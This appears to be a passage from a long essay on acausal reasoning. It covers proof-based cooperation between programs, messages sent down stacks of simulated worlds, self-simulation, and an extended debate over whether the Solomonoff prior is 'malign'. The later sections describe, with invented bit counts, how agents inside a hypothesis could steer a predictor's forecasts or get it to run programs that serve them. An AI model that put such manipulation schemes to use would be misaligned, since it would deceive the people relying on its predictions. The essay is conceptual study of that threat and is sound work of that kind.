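Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about programs of this kind, thinks simulation isn't the most efficient way for distant civilisations to reach an agreement. They could use much less computation by writing arguments or formal proofs about each other, because an argument about an argument can end, while a simulation of a simulation would go on forever.

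One such program searches for a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate", and cooperates if it finds one. When it faces a copy of itself, both halves of the statement mean the same thing, so the proof is trivial. An extra space in the opponent's code makes no difference, since the proof concerns what the code does.

Another program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two of these programs can cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic, even though their reasoning looks as circular as two programs that run each other. According to the theorem, if a suitable formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P is provable, each program will find a proof that its opponent cooperates and will cooperate itself, so P will be true. The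 system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and both programs cooperate.

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Oesterheld told Filan that Critch has shown the argument still works if each program checks only proofs up to some length, provided the limits are high enough. The two limits needn't be equal.

The outcome depends on which statement the programs try to prove. If each program defects when it can prove that its opponent defects, and cooperates otherwise, the same reasoning leads both to defect.

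Critch is right that nested proofs avoid the regress, but they don't always take less computation than simulations, because searching for a proof can take an impractical amount. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of an opponent that is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network. A simulator only needs to be able to run the opponent. As with Newcomb's predictor, a simulation can also give a follower of CDT a reason to cooperate, while a proof can't.

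Ines and Omar wouldn't have to agree on a method in advance. Oesterheld proves that his own simulating program and both of these proof-based programs cooperate with one another. Suppose Ines submits the simulating program, and Omar's program looks for a proof that if it cooperates, hers will too. Her program either cooperates or copies his program's choice, so the statement is true and easy to prove. His program therefore cooperates, and hers does too.

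The simulating program can fail against an opponent with stricter requirements. Suppose Omar's program cooperates only if it can also prove that hers would defect with at least some minimum probability against a program that always defects. With e = 0.1, hers does so 90% of the time. Both programs cooperate if the minimum is 80%, but if it is 95%, his defects and hers cooperates only 10% of the time.

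## If the simulators are simulated too, does a message sent down also arrive from above?

Suppose that Ines and Omar, instead of simulating each other as equals, belong to a chain. Omar simulates Ines's world, Ines simulates a third world where Petra lives, and somebody may simulate Omar's. Ines can send a message into Petra's world, such as a recipe for a vaccine. If she does, should she expect to receive one from Omar?

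Ines's decision to send a message down to Petra is arguably evidence that a message will reach Ines from above. If Omar exists, he faces the same decision about Ines that she faces about Petra, and he reasons about it in much the same way. So if she decides to send a message, he probably does too. No signal has to travel up the chain, and Omar doesn't have to watch what she does.

*I Don't Know, Timmy, Being God Is a Big Responsibility*, a short story from the website Things Of Interest, is set in a stack of simulated worlds. Its author is Sam Hughes, a writer and software developer in the UK who uses the internet handle qntm. The story concerns a secret project that outsiders know as quantum computing, which the narrator calls "a mind-boggling understatement".

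In an online discussion of the story, one reader describes its worlds as an infinite tower, in which each world contains an infinitely powerful computer that simulates the next. All the worlds are deterministic, start in the same state and obey the same laws, so they are identical until somebody interferes. Another reader imagines the people on level 558 making a cube in the world below them, while the people on level 557 make the same cube in the world below them.

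### Ten worlds and nine messages

Suppose a finite stack has N + 1 worlds, numbered from 0 at the base level to N. Each world simulates the next, except world N, which hasn't built a simulation yet. If every civilisation that runs a simulation puts one message into it, every world except world 0 receives one, so in a stack of ten worlds, nine receive a message.

However, Ines knows that she isn't in world N, because she runs a simulation. Only N − 1 worlds send a message, and N − 2 of those receive one. In a stack of ten, if she is equally likely to be in any of the nine worlds that send, her chance of receiving a message is 8/9. This correction matters more in a short stack. With three worlds, her chance is 1/2 instead of 2/3. With two, it is zero, because only the base-level civilisation sends a message.

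Ines may also doubt that she has simulators, or that they would act as she does. Suppose a message from above is worth $1,000 to her and sending one costs her $100. She thinks there is a 50% chance that she has simulators. If they exist, she thinks there is a 90% chance they send a message if she sends one, and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Sending raises her overall chance of receiving a message from 10% to 45%. Under EDT, sending has an expected net value of 0.35 × $1,000 − $100, or $250.

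Under CDT, sending loses her $100, because nothing she puts in Petra's world affects Omar's decision. Hanson recommends basing decisions on a weighted average over the worlds one might live in. Averaging doesn't change this result, since she loses the $100 in every one of those worlds.

Ines could still have ordinary causal reasons to send the message. If it is worth $1,000 to Petra, sending it is worthwhile as long as Ines values a dollar for Petra at more than ten cents of her own. Or Omar might watch how Ines treats Petra and treat Ines the same way. If she thinks there is more than a 10% chance of that, sending is worth the cost even if she cares only about herself.

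Under FDT, whether Ines should send a message depends on where the 35 percentage points come from. If they come entirely from a decision procedure that she and Omar share, FDT gives the same answer as EDT. But simulators who like sending messages might also prefer to create worlds full of people who like sending them. Ines's generosity would then be evidence of Omar's, although his decision wouldn't depend on hers. If only five of the 35 points come from the shared procedure, under FDT sending brings her $50 and costs her $100.

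### After the first message

Even if all the civilisations that run simulations are exact copies when they send their first message, they differ afterwards, because worlds 1 to 9 have each received something and world 0 has not. If Ines knows that everyone follows the policy, she can infer from an empty desk that she is at the base level. A reader of qntm's story suggests that world 0 could then tell the people below that they are in world 1. They could in turn tell the people in world 2 their number, and with each round of messages the people in one more world would learn where they are.

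Whether the messages continue depends on how each civilisation responds to the ones it receives. The table shows how many messages arrive in a stack of ten worlds under three rules.

| Rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always send | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Send at first, but stop after a round in which nothing arrives | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Send only after receiving a message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

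Under the second rule, world 0 stops after the first round. World 1 then receives nothing in the second round and stops too, and one more world stops each round. Under the last rule, which resembles fair reciprocity, nobody ever sends a message because the base level never receives one. Only a policy that ignores whether a message has arrived keeps the choices the same.

Under that policy, world 0 pays $100 a round and can never get anything back. If Ines judges the policy as though she could still be in any of the nine worlds that send, it is worth 8/9 × $1,000 − $100, or about $789 a round. If she judges it after finding her desk empty, and cares only about herself, she should stop. As in the puzzle about the button that makes copies, FDT doesn't settle whose benefit counts, so its followers could use either calculation. Under EDT, once Ines knows she is at the base level, she has no reason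 to continue unless she cares about Petra.

### Building an afterlife in order to have one

In 2015 a writer on an internet forum applied the same reasoning to life after death, and suggested building simulations whose inhabitants move into a long, pleasant afterlife within the same simulation when they die. The inhabitants would be new people, not recreations of the dead, and they wouldn't know whether they were simulated. If a civilisation built many such simulations, its members would have more reason to think that they lived in one, and that their own dead were already in its afterlife.

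The post compares people who might find this attractive to one-boxers, and to Calvinists, who pray and go to church although they believe God has already decided whom to save. Even a two-boxer who expected nothing from her own efforts could be comforted that such people exist, because their enthusiasm makes it more likely that similar people succeeded one level up. The post uses made-up figures to show how confidence might grow. Someone who has just learned of the simulation argument might put her chance of being simulated at 1%, then raise it to 4% when people start collecting money for the project, to 50% when they switch the simulations on, and to 95% if nearly all the simulated civilisations go on to build simulations of their own.

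One critic replied that if our world isn't simulated, nothing we build can make it so, and if it is, we don't need to build anything. The writer answered that credence can change while the facts stay the same. The chance that the bottom card of a shuffled deck is the queen of hearts is 1/52. If somebody turns over 27 other cards and none is the queen of hearts, the chance rises to 1/25, even though the bottom card is the same.

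The analogy is sound, but it doesn't give Ines a reason to build anything. Her credence would rise in the same way if she saw through a telescope that a distant civilisation much like hers was building these simulations, even if she had done nothing. Another commenter, who defended the evidential claim, thought enthusiasm for the proposal would justify at most a tiny increase in anyone's belief in an afterlife.

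A third commenter went further, arguing that nobody can tell which copy she is and that all the copies make the same decision. So although no copy can change whether she is simulated, their shared decision changes how many simulated copies there are. The objection to the evidential answer in the button puzzle applies here too. If Ines's procedure returns "don't build", nobody who exists is any worse off.

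The proposal is stronger if the simulations will run anyway and Ines only has to decide whether to add an afterlife. If Omar makes that decision by the same procedure, then under FDT whether she gets an afterlife depends on what the procedure returns. The critic's dilemma doesn't rule this out, because a simulated world can exist with or without an afterlife. A follower of CDT would add an afterlife only for the sake of the people below, or because someone above might be watching.

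Another reader gave an extreme case of the evidential version. Suppose Ines will lose her job tomorrow unless a one-in-a-thousand event occurs. She plans to run a million simulations of herself as she is today and have the event occur in every one. If she does this, 1,000,001 versions of Ines have her present memories, and at most one of them will lose her job. She can therefore be almost certain that she will keep hers. Yet the original Ines's chance of keeping her job is still one in a thousand.

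The length of the afterlife causes a further difficulty. If it lasts 100 times as long as ordinary life, simulated people spend 100 of every 101 years in it, yet Ines is still in ordinary life. If she thinks of this moment as a random one from all those she might be living through, that is strong evidence against the hypothesis, and a credence of 50% would fall to 1/102, or about 1%. In general, for an afterlife of L ordinary lifetimes, a 50% credence would fall to 1/(L + 2), so she should expect L/(L + 2) lifetimes of afterlife on average. That is less than one lifetime however large L is, which undermines the writer's suggestion that trillions of lifetimes might justify the effort even if success is very unlikely. She can avoid this result by thinking of herself as a random person instead of thinking of this as a random moment, because everybody has an ordinary life first.

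Someone who prefers not to be simulated could reverse the argument and refuse to run simulations. In a separate discussion of that idea, a commenter objected that the plan would fail if even one advanced civilisation in a billion ran them. If each of these exceptions ran more than a billion simulations, simulated worlds would still outnumber the rest. Ines's refusal is some evidence of what civilisations that reason as she does will do, but very little evidence of what the exceptions will do.

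### Can a world contain an exact simulation of itself?

The tower in the story consists of perfect copies. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute has studied whether a world could contain such a copy of itself. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2025), he proves that it is mathematically possible for us to be in a simulation that we ourselves are running. He assumes a form of the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a computer can calculate anything a physical system can do. He also assumes that the universe can run any computer program, including one that calculates the universe.

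His main tool is Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can obtain its own complete text and use it. The program can reconstruct the text rather than store a full copy, which would make the program longer than itself. For example, anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction: Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:".

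A program that has its own text can run it, and the copy can do the same. Suppose the program needs 1,000 steps to set this up, and then ten steps for each step of the copy. After 1,001,000 steps, the copy has completed 100,000. The copy's own copy has completed 9,900, and the next one down has completed 890 and is still setting up. Each copy falls further behind the program that runs it, so the simulation never catches up with the present. But this also means that only finitely many copies exist at any moment, so the regress doesn't need an infinitely fast computer.

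Memory is a harder limit. A machine with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states. A world that contains the machine and anything else has more, so the machine can't represent all of them exactly. It might manage if the world were regular enough for a compressed description to suffice. Aaronson's *The quantum computer that knows all* (2020) discusses *Devs*, a television series about a machine that can reconstruct the past and predict the future. One reader commented that a finite system can't simulate itself from the inside, because the simulation must include the machine itself, leading to a regress that needs infinite resources. Aaronson agreed. This is consistent with Wolpert's result, because the recursion theorem applies to idealised computers that never run out of memory.

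According to a comment under Aaronson's *Does it come with a 14-Gyr warranty?*, our own causal region is also limited, to about 10^122 qubits, or quantum bits. Anyone simulating our universe would probably want significantly more, since every simulation has some overhead. The simulators' universe could have the same laws as ours, but its physical constants would have to allow a larger region. Every world in a stack must therefore be smaller than the one above it. If each world could devote a thousandth of its memory to the next, the world ten levels down would have 10^30 times less memory than the top one.

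*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) also argues that even a very advanced civilisation couldn't compute every physical event in its own past, so any ancestor-simulation would only approximate the real history. This doesn't defeat the message argument, because only the reasoning that leads to the decision has to match, not the whole world, as with the imperfect copies who had to choose a button.

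In an exact self-simulation, there would be two identical instances of us, and Wolpert considers it meaningless to ask which is really us. His framework also allows closed loops of universes that simulate one another, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Nothing prevents our universe from simulating the universe which is simulating it* (2026). A loop has no base level, so if every world in it sends a message down, every world also receives one from above.

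However, if Ines puts a note on her simulated copy's desk and no such note appeared on her own desk at the same point in her history, the copy's history diverges from hers and she is no longer simulating herself. In an exact self-simulation, she can send down only a note she has already received, which makes it hard to say who composed it.

### An agent who sees the forecast

Another reader of Aaronson's post proposed testing the machine in *Devs* with a lamp programmed to be on in one second's time if and only if the machine shows that it will be off. Let x be 1 if the machine shows the lamp on and 0 if it shows the lamp off. The lamp's actual state is 1 − x, so the forecast is right only if x = 1 − x. That would make x one half, which is neither on nor off. The reader was complaining that the technical experts in such dramas never try to break anything, and Aaronson agreed. The post itself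 mentions the severe difficulty of forcing nature to find a fixed point, which here means a forecast that remains true after people see it and act on it.

Some forecasts lead the people who hear them to make them come true. In an example from a third reader, someone learns from a reliable machine that he will win the lottery with six particular numbers, so he rushes out to buy that ticket. But if the machine shows a hitman killing him in Damascus, he leaves Damascus.

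Forecasting a probability instead of a definite event doesn't always make an accurate forecast possible. If the lamp comes on with probability 1 − p when the machine displays p, a display of 50% is accurate. But Ines could turn the lamp on whenever the display is 50% or lower, and leave it off otherwise. Then every forecast is wrong, because the lamp is certain to come on if the display is 50% or lower and certain to stay off if it is higher.

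Omar can still predict Ines by running an exact copy of her, provided he keeps the result to himself.

The same limit applies to programs that simulate themselves. By Kleene's theorem, a program can obtain its own text, run it, and then do the opposite of what that run does. This creates no contradiction because the program never finishes, like the two programs in the prisoner's dilemma that ran each other. No method can always predict, in a finite time, what any program will do, because a program could apply the method to itself and do the opposite.

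Wolpert uses a more general result, Rice's theorem, to derive limits on simulation and self-simulation. The theorem shows that for any non-trivial question about what programs compute, no single method can give the answer for every program. So Ines has no general way to tell from a simulated world's code whether anyone in it will ever send a message, and she may have to run it and wait, perhaps forever.

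In a stack of worlds, people can do the opposite of what they see in the world below, but only if the worlds differ. Suppose each of the ten worlds has a lamp and a screen showing the lamp in the world below, and Ines's counterpart in each world sets her own lamp to the opposite. World 9 has no world below it to show, so she leaves the lamp off there. The lamp in world 8 is then on, the one in world 7 is off, and so on up the stack. One reader of qntm's story wondered whether a stack of worlds might settle into a repeating cycle instead of becoming identical at every level, and these lamps form such a cycle.

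So Omar can send Ines a vaccine recipe without any paradox, but news of her own future can cause a problem. He might have already lived through next Tuesday and send her his diary of it. If nobody sent him such a diary before his own Tuesday, she now knows something he didn't know at the same point, and her choices from then on are weaker evidence about his.

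## Can agents inside a hypothesis change the predictions of someone who reasons with it?

Omar could send Ines a vaccine recipe because he was running her world. He might instead only consider her world as a hypothesis, because a short program that would compute it might explain the bits from a camera on his roof. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that people in Ines's position might control what someone like Omar predicts.

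### Predicting with every program at once

Suppose Omar wants to predict the camera's next bit and will consider every explanation that a computer program could give. He can use the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior after its inventor, Ray Solomonoff. It gives a string of bits x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total probability from exceeding 1. One can also think of M(x) as the result of a lottery. If Omar chose each bit of a program by tossing a fair coin, M(x) would be the chance that the program's output began with x. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* builds the theory in this way, from the probability of sampling a hypothesis at random.

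After seeing x, Omar gives a 1 the probability

M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

Suppose the camera has produced 0101 and only two programs print sequences that begin that way. A 10-bit program prints 01 over and over, and a 13-bit program prints 0101 followed by only 1s. (These lengths are invented.) The shorter program has eight times the weight, so Omar assigns a probability of 8/9 to the next digit being 0. If a 1 appears instead, he drops the shorter program because its prediction was wrong.

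The length of a program depends on the programming language, so there are many universal priors. None of them is computable, because no general method can tell whether a program will ever print anything. Defenders reply that the different priors converge as data come in, and that computable approximations exist. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that these replies conflict, because computable approximations don't always converge.

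*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the standard guarantee that, with the exact prior, Omar's predictions become accurate after enough observations, provided that a computable process generates the data. For example, if the process is a single 300-bit program that prints a fixed sequence, M gives the data a probability of at least 2^−300, however much of it arrives. Each time Omar gives the correct bit less than an even chance, he more than halves the probability he has given to the sequence so far, so he can make fewer than 300 such mistakes. But the guarantee doesn't restrict when he makes them, and Christiano worries that somebody else could choose when they happen.

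### Short programs with people in them

Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, asks what the shortest program would be for predicting what a certain person types next. It could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning, and then pick out the typing. The largest simulation might be the shortest program, because the Solomonoff prior does not depend on how long a program runs, and the beginning of a universe may be easier to describe than a room with a person in it. Xu also considers a program that simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and prints what the person types in their simulation.

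The shortest description of something can include such a detour. Xu invents a programming language in which the programmer must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The language also has a command that runs quoted text as ordinary code. For almost every long program, the shortest version types each letter of that command ten times and puts everything else in quotation marks.

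Christiano's argument has five steps:

1. Some very short programs compute worlds with simple laws. Agents evolve in some of these worlds and spread through them.
2. The agents discover their own laws of physics and notice how short a program for them would be. They infer that anyone who predicts with the universal prior gives their world a substantial weight.
3. They work out which parts of their world such a program would be most likely to print, and take control of those parts.
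4. They work out what data these predictors have seen, and make the parts they control match it.
5. When a prediction becomes important enough to them, they produce something other than the true continuation.

Until the last step, the program predicts Omar's data perfectly, so it passes every test he can give it. Xu imagines Omar using the prior to decide which program to write and run next. The agents could then get him to run one that serves their purposes, or even one that creates them in his world.

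One reader objected that a program which predicts a million bits correctly and then goes wrong must be longer than one that is always right, because it needs the same information plus an instruction to switch. Christiano answered that the program contains no such instruction. It runs a few simple laws and prints the state of one location at regular intervals. The switch happens because agents evolve in that world and find it useful. He added that similar reasoning would wrongly imply that the shortest program for the universe is longer than the shortest program for the Earth in 1997, since simulating the universe includes simulating the Earth in 1997. The reader went back to the original post and withdrew the objection.

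### Finding the output channel

A program that computes Ines's world computes far more than a string of bits, so it needs an output channel, which is a rule that selects part of the world as the predicted data. Xu gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from 2100 onward, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People could choose what this program prints by moving iron. The rule is complicated, so the program has little weight, and people who wanted more influence would look for simpler rules.

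Simple channels are easier to picture in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. A program could run the grid and print the state of one cell at regular intervals. Agents on the grid might guess that a cell that was on at the start takes fewer bits to specify than one far away, and that printing its state takes fewer bits than printing the opposite. They would therefore try to control the cells near where their world began.

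In many simple channels, printing starts at the first step, long before anyone has evolved to interfere with it. A program for a channel that starts later must specify when to start, but so must any program that predicts Omar's camera, which somebody built billions of years after his universe began. A large starting time need not take many bits to specify, since 10^1000 is much shorter to write than most numbers of its size. The program could also wait for a trigger before printing, such as a pattern that would almost never occur by accident. The agents could then take as long as they liked to prepare.

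Christiano later described how this might look to the agents inside the hypothesis. A very old civilisation discovers that its physics is equivalent to a Turing machine with only 22 states. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The civilisation has simulated a vast number of others, and it knows that perhaps one in a million of them uses Turing machines to define a universal prior. Its people see nothing profound about Turing machines, so they take the discovery as a clue that they may be living in the imagination of someone thinking about such a prior.

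The agents devote a tiny share of their resources to influencing the person who reasons with the hypothesis, though they never find out whether it worked. They might conduct high-energy experiments that produce events never seen in nature, arrange star-sized clumps of matter in a pattern, or build cameras throughout their galaxy. Each of these would control what a few of the possible programs print.

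### Counting the bits

Whether Omar should worry depends on which program is shorter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intended model, which computes Omar's universe and reads his camera, needs 100 bits for the laws of physics and 200 bits to locate the camera's data. The program that computes Ines's world also needs 100 bits for its laws, plus 40 bits for its output channel. Her people have many predictors to choose from and may imitate somebody else's data, so targeting Omar adds more bits. If they imitate his data with probability 2^−140, it adds 140 bits.

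| | Intended model | Ines's world, cheap targeting | Ines's world, costly targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 100 bits | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Locating the data, or the output channel | 200 bits | 40 bits | 40 bits |
| Targeting Omar's data | none | 140 bits | 180 bits |
| Total | 300 bits | 280 bits | 320 bits |

Each extra bit in a hypothesis halves its weight. If targeting takes few bits, Ines's world has about a million (2^20) times the weight of the intended model. If her people then switch to a 0 where the camera will show a 1, Omar gives the 0 a probability of about 99.9999%. If targeting takes many bits, the odds are reversed, and he gives the 0 a probability of about one in a million.

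To match the intended model, Ines's people have to save 140 bits by being selective about what they imitate. If they chose at random, according to the weights in the prior, they would hit Omar's data with probability 2^−300, just as the intended model does. Targeting would then take 300 bits, much more than either figure, and her program would need 440 bits in total and have no chance.

Christiano thinks agents inside a hypothesis can change the predictions of someone who reasons with it, because most data aren't worth imitating. The agents can ignore places where nobody predicts with a universal prior, predictors whose programming language makes Ines's world long to describe, and decisions with low stakes. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable language, and that one decision in a thousand is important. If the figure for languages is one in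 a billion, ignoring unsuitable languages and unimportant decisions saves about 40 bits. The rest of the saving depends on how rare it is to use a universal prior. If the places where people do so have 10^−36 of the total weight, ignoring the others saves another 120 bits, and targeting Omar takes 140 bits. If they have 10^−24 of it, ignoring the others saves only 80 bits, and targeting him takes 180.

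Nobody knows any of these fractions, and an error of a factor of a million in one of them is enough to move the result from even odds to near certainty in either direction.

Xu also tries to estimate the size of a program with agents in it. Programmers who compete to write very short code have written the Game of Life in 6 bytes, in a language well suited to it. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square and 2 for the output channel, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The starting pattern is the weak point, because although he notes that ten cells are enough to start a pattern that grows forever, evolving intelligence requires much more than that. He presents the figure only as a guess, and his full range is 10 to 1,000 bytes.

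Xu compares the thousand bytes for a world full of agents with the information in Omar's data, which show that Omar is using a particular universal prior to make an important decision. Xu estimates that information at about a million bytes, so a thousand seems trivial. But this comparison supports the argument less than it appears to, because the intended model has to account for the same million bytes. If it does so in 20 fewer bits than the world full of agents, it is still favored by about a million to one.

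### Can the agents hit a target they can't see?

In an almost line-by-line reply to Christiano's post, Michael Cohen doubts that Ines's people could control their output channel. He pictures a machine that holds their world on its work tapes and writes to a separate output tape that it never reads. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so no experiment in their world can reveal what the machine writes there.

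In his example, the machine's rules for printing have 80 entries, each equally likely to be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". People who had discovered everything else about their machine would still face 3^80 possibilities, so guessing the right one would take about 127 bits. For every machine that prints 1 at a given point, an equally simple one prints 0 there. If Ines's people want the next bit to be a 1, they seem to have no reason to prefer one action over another.

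Cohen also thinks a special-looking location would be a bad place to leave a message. If the output came from a very simple part of the agents' world, a much shorter program could have printed the same thing without computing a civilisation. A world with a large weight should therefore print something complicated, which its people couldn't change without disrupting much of their society.

Christiano agrees that Ines's people can't know the channel, but he thinks Cohen makes the wrong comparison. The intended model has to find Omar's camera, and a rule that reads the magnetic state of a hard drive on a moving planet is extremely unlikely too. Unlike the people who built the camera, Ines's people are trying to make their messages easy for a program to find, and they only need a channel more likely than the camera. They can ignore the channels that nobody could control and write to many of the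 others at once.

The symmetry between 0 and 1 matters little for the same reason. Suppose Ines's people write 010...0111 and the machine swaps the digits, printing 101...1000. This output disagrees with Omar's data from the first bit, so it has no influence on him. Only the machines that don't swap the digits count, which halves the weight of both the message and the camera.

Cohen then asks why sensible agents would act on a wild guess. Someone choosing between a sure prize worth 0.9 and an even chance of a prize worth 1 doesn't toss a coin and then act as though she knew the result. If the agents' rationality gives them no reason to choose a channel or pursue the project, a program needs extra bits to make them do it. Christiano answers that occasional attempts can be worthwhile. If Ines's world has a lead of 1,000 to 1 and its people decide to act with probability one half, the lead falls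 to 500 to 1. This halves their expected use of resources but lowers their share of Omar's prediction only from 99.9% to 99.8%.

Near the end of the exchange, Cohen estimated how many bits each stage would take. His central guesses were 18 bits for agents to emerge, 18 for the output not to have started yet, 40 for a good guess about the channel, 15 for a decision to imitate important data, and 5 for a decision to mislead, for a total of 96. He estimated 30 bits for a direct program that searches possible worlds for important data and prints what it finds, without relying on agents who might mislead anyone. After further discussion he lowered the 40 to 25, which reduces the total to 81, still 51 bits more than the direct program.

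Christiano answered that a program able to search worlds for important predictions could instead search for signals that agents had set up to be found, and that these signals should be easier to specify. Cohen's preliminary view was that the two searches would differ by only about 8 to 15 bits. His revised guess about the channel also ranged widely, from 15 to 60 bits.

Christiano's comparison with the camera answers the claim that agents who can't see the output are helpless. The direct program is a harder problem for him, because the agents' advantage comes from concentrating on data that matter to somebody, and a short program that did this without agents would have the same advantage.

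### Would anyone go to the trouble?

To imitate Omar's data, Ines's people would have to study huge numbers of possible universes, find the predictors inside them, and work out which decisions those predictors cared about. Another critic, whose objections were deliberately modest, thought Ines's people might prefer to use the computing power for something they valued more directly, such as simulating happy copies of themselves. They would gain only a little influence from imitating the data, because they would be competing with many similar civilisations.

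Christiano replied that they could do the calculations once and send the results through many channels. He also thought the point about competition was self-defeating. If few civilisations try to manipulate the prior, each one that tries gets a lot of influence, so more will join in. The returns become small only when manipulators already have most of the weight, and by then they can distort Omar's predictions.

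He conceded more about the computation needed to simulate history in detail. If the best predictions of Omar's camera require an exact simulation of events around it, the simulation might take too much computation for Ines's people. The prior could then be harmless for real data after all. The intended model doesn't have this problem, because the prior doesn't penalize computing time.

Manipulators with different aims might also cancel one another out. Xu gives two reasons to doubt this. First, a program's weight falls so quickly with its length that one world may dominate, since a program just ten bits shorter than its rivals has 1,024 times the weight of each. Second, a hundred equally influential worlds could share Omar's resources if each tried to exert influence with a probability of 1%. Each would then get a hundredth of the resources on average, which might be plenty if they were vast.

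Some channels might also be too fast to control. A program could print a cell's state at every tick of the Game of Life, and perhaps no machine on the grid could set a cell that often. Xu suggests that agents could compute their message in advance and broadcast it quickly. If their physics ruled that out, they would have to use a slower channel, which would take a few more bits to specify.

### A prior that nobody can compute

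A blogger known as nostalgebraist raised a problem that most presentations of the argument omit. No program can compute the universal prior, so Ines's people can simulate only people who use a computable substitute. People who need answers in practice want them quickly, so their substitute will favour fast programs. The program that contains Ines's world is very slow, because it has to compute stars and galaxies before it outputs anything useful. Her people can therefore influence the universal prior, but they can study only people who use practical methods, which they can't influence.

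Suppose a practical method did consider the program that computes Ines's world. To see how the method's user responds, her people would have to simulate him running a copy of their world. As in Wolpert's self-simulating computers, that copy would lag behind the original. By the time they saw which part of their world he was reading, the events there might be far in their past.

One reader thought this set the standard too high. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will judge the advice without recreating the government and all ten experts. Ines's people might likewise predict Omar's method in general terms and treat that approximation as good enough.

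Nostalgebraist answered that a small error can change the result completely. The layer of air that clings to a wing is very thin, but a model that leaves it out will get the forces on the wing wrong. If Omar uses an approximate model of Ines, who uses a rougher model of Omar, who uses a still rougher model of Ines, the errors could grow at each level until nothing useful remained. The reader pointed out that chess programs also have to consider players who are thinking about each other, yet can play well even if they assume random moves deep in the game.

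A third participant suspected that a message sent this way would turn out to be noise, because its senders could see their own future in the simulation and do the opposite. The reader disagreed, arguing that if there are 2^100 possible actions and only two are consistent with everybody's predictions, someone who knows this has 99 bits of information about what will happen. The example shows that informative messages aren't ruled out in principle. But nobody in the discussion produced a formal model in which Ines could choose such a message and send it, so nostalgebraist's doubt seems reasonable until someone does.

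Charlie Steiner accepts that the prior is malign but thinks it is not a big deal. The simplest reason to agree with him is that nobody can use this prior. A predictor with limited computing power can't wait for whole universes to run, and it may penalise slow programs deliberately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Omar divides each program's weight by the number of steps it takes, and that the 280-bit program for Ines's world takes 10^60 steps. The penalty adds about 200 bits to its effective length, for a total of 480. A crude model of Omar's street might need 400 bits but only 10^9 steps, which adds about 30. The crude model then has about 2^50 times as much weight as the program for Ines's world, whereas without the penalty it would have 2^120 times less. The penalty would reduce the intended model's weight just as much if that model also computes a universe from its beginning.

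Limited computing power doesn't remove every risk. A short, fast program could contain a small world whose agents had found a better way of predicting than Omar's. It is unsettled whether a prior that favors fast programs would give such agents much weight. Omar might also reason about slow worlds without running them. If he concluded that most of the weight belonged to worlds with manipulative inhabitants and adopted their forecasts without question, his own reasoning would carry out the manipulation for them. A participant in the discussion of nostalgebraist's post doubted that AI systems trained by current methods would be so naive, because they could notice the manipulation and discount it, as people can.

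Other ways of predicting have related problems. Omar could ask where in the physical world a predictor would receive his data, instead of which program prints them. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes how aliens might exploit this by guessing his data, building predictors like his, and feeding them the guessed data followed by bits the aliens choose, such as a manipulative message. Omar's predictor then has reason to predict those bits too. David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the worry doesn't depend on the universal prior and extends to any reasoner who might be simulated.

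### Influencing someone who never runs the world

In the pure version of the argument, no signal passes from Ines to Omar, and no computer needs to have run her world. The program's output is a mathematical fact, and her decisions are part of the calculation that determines it, just as her choice on Friday determined what Monday's file would produce. If Omar had a device that gave him exact values of M, her decisions would have an entirely acausal influence on his predictions, even if he had never imagined that her world had inhabitants.

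No ordinary computer could be such a device, so a real Omar has to estimate M's predictions. He can do this without running Ines's world or knowing anything about her in particular, but her choices can affect his estimate only to the extent that his reasoning reflects how people in such worlds would choose. If he ignores those people or guesses their choices wrongly, nothing Ines builds will change his prediction.

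Christiano says that the civilisation in his argument is being "imagined or reasoned about", not simulated, and he expects many people to disagree with him mainly about whether this gives it a reason to act. Under CDT, Ines's people have no reason to arrange stars for Omar's benefit. Under FDT they might, if Omar's estimate depends on the same decision procedure they are using. Suppose targeting takes few bits. If only one civilisation in a thousand would act on this reason, the program for Ines's world loses about 10 bits but still outweighs the intended model by about 1,000 to 1. If only one in a billion would, the program loses about 30 bits and the intended model outweighs it by about 1,000 to 1. Christiano acknowledges that the argument fails if no civilisation would act on this reason.

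He describes a mixed case that he considers the most robust. Omar might simulate the early history of some civilisations to find out whether they commit to manipulating the prior, then use the results to estimate what the prior contains. People in those early histories would have an ordinary causal reason to make the commitment, because Omar would be watching. Their descendants would have to carry it out in the later history, which Omar never simulates.

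Acausal reasoning can also favour leaving the prior alone. Ines's people may want to use the prior themselves, to work out what kind of world they live in. If other civilisations reason as they do, then by deciding to mislead Omar they would in effect be deciding that somebody will mislead them, and they would spend resources doing it. Nostalgebraist and another participant agreed that civilisations might therefore all refrain, and everybody could then safely trust the prior. This argument depends on the potential manipulators also being potential victims. A civilisation that never needed the prior for its own predictions would not have this reason to refrain.

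## Can copies that receive the same message sway a reasoner outside the simulation?

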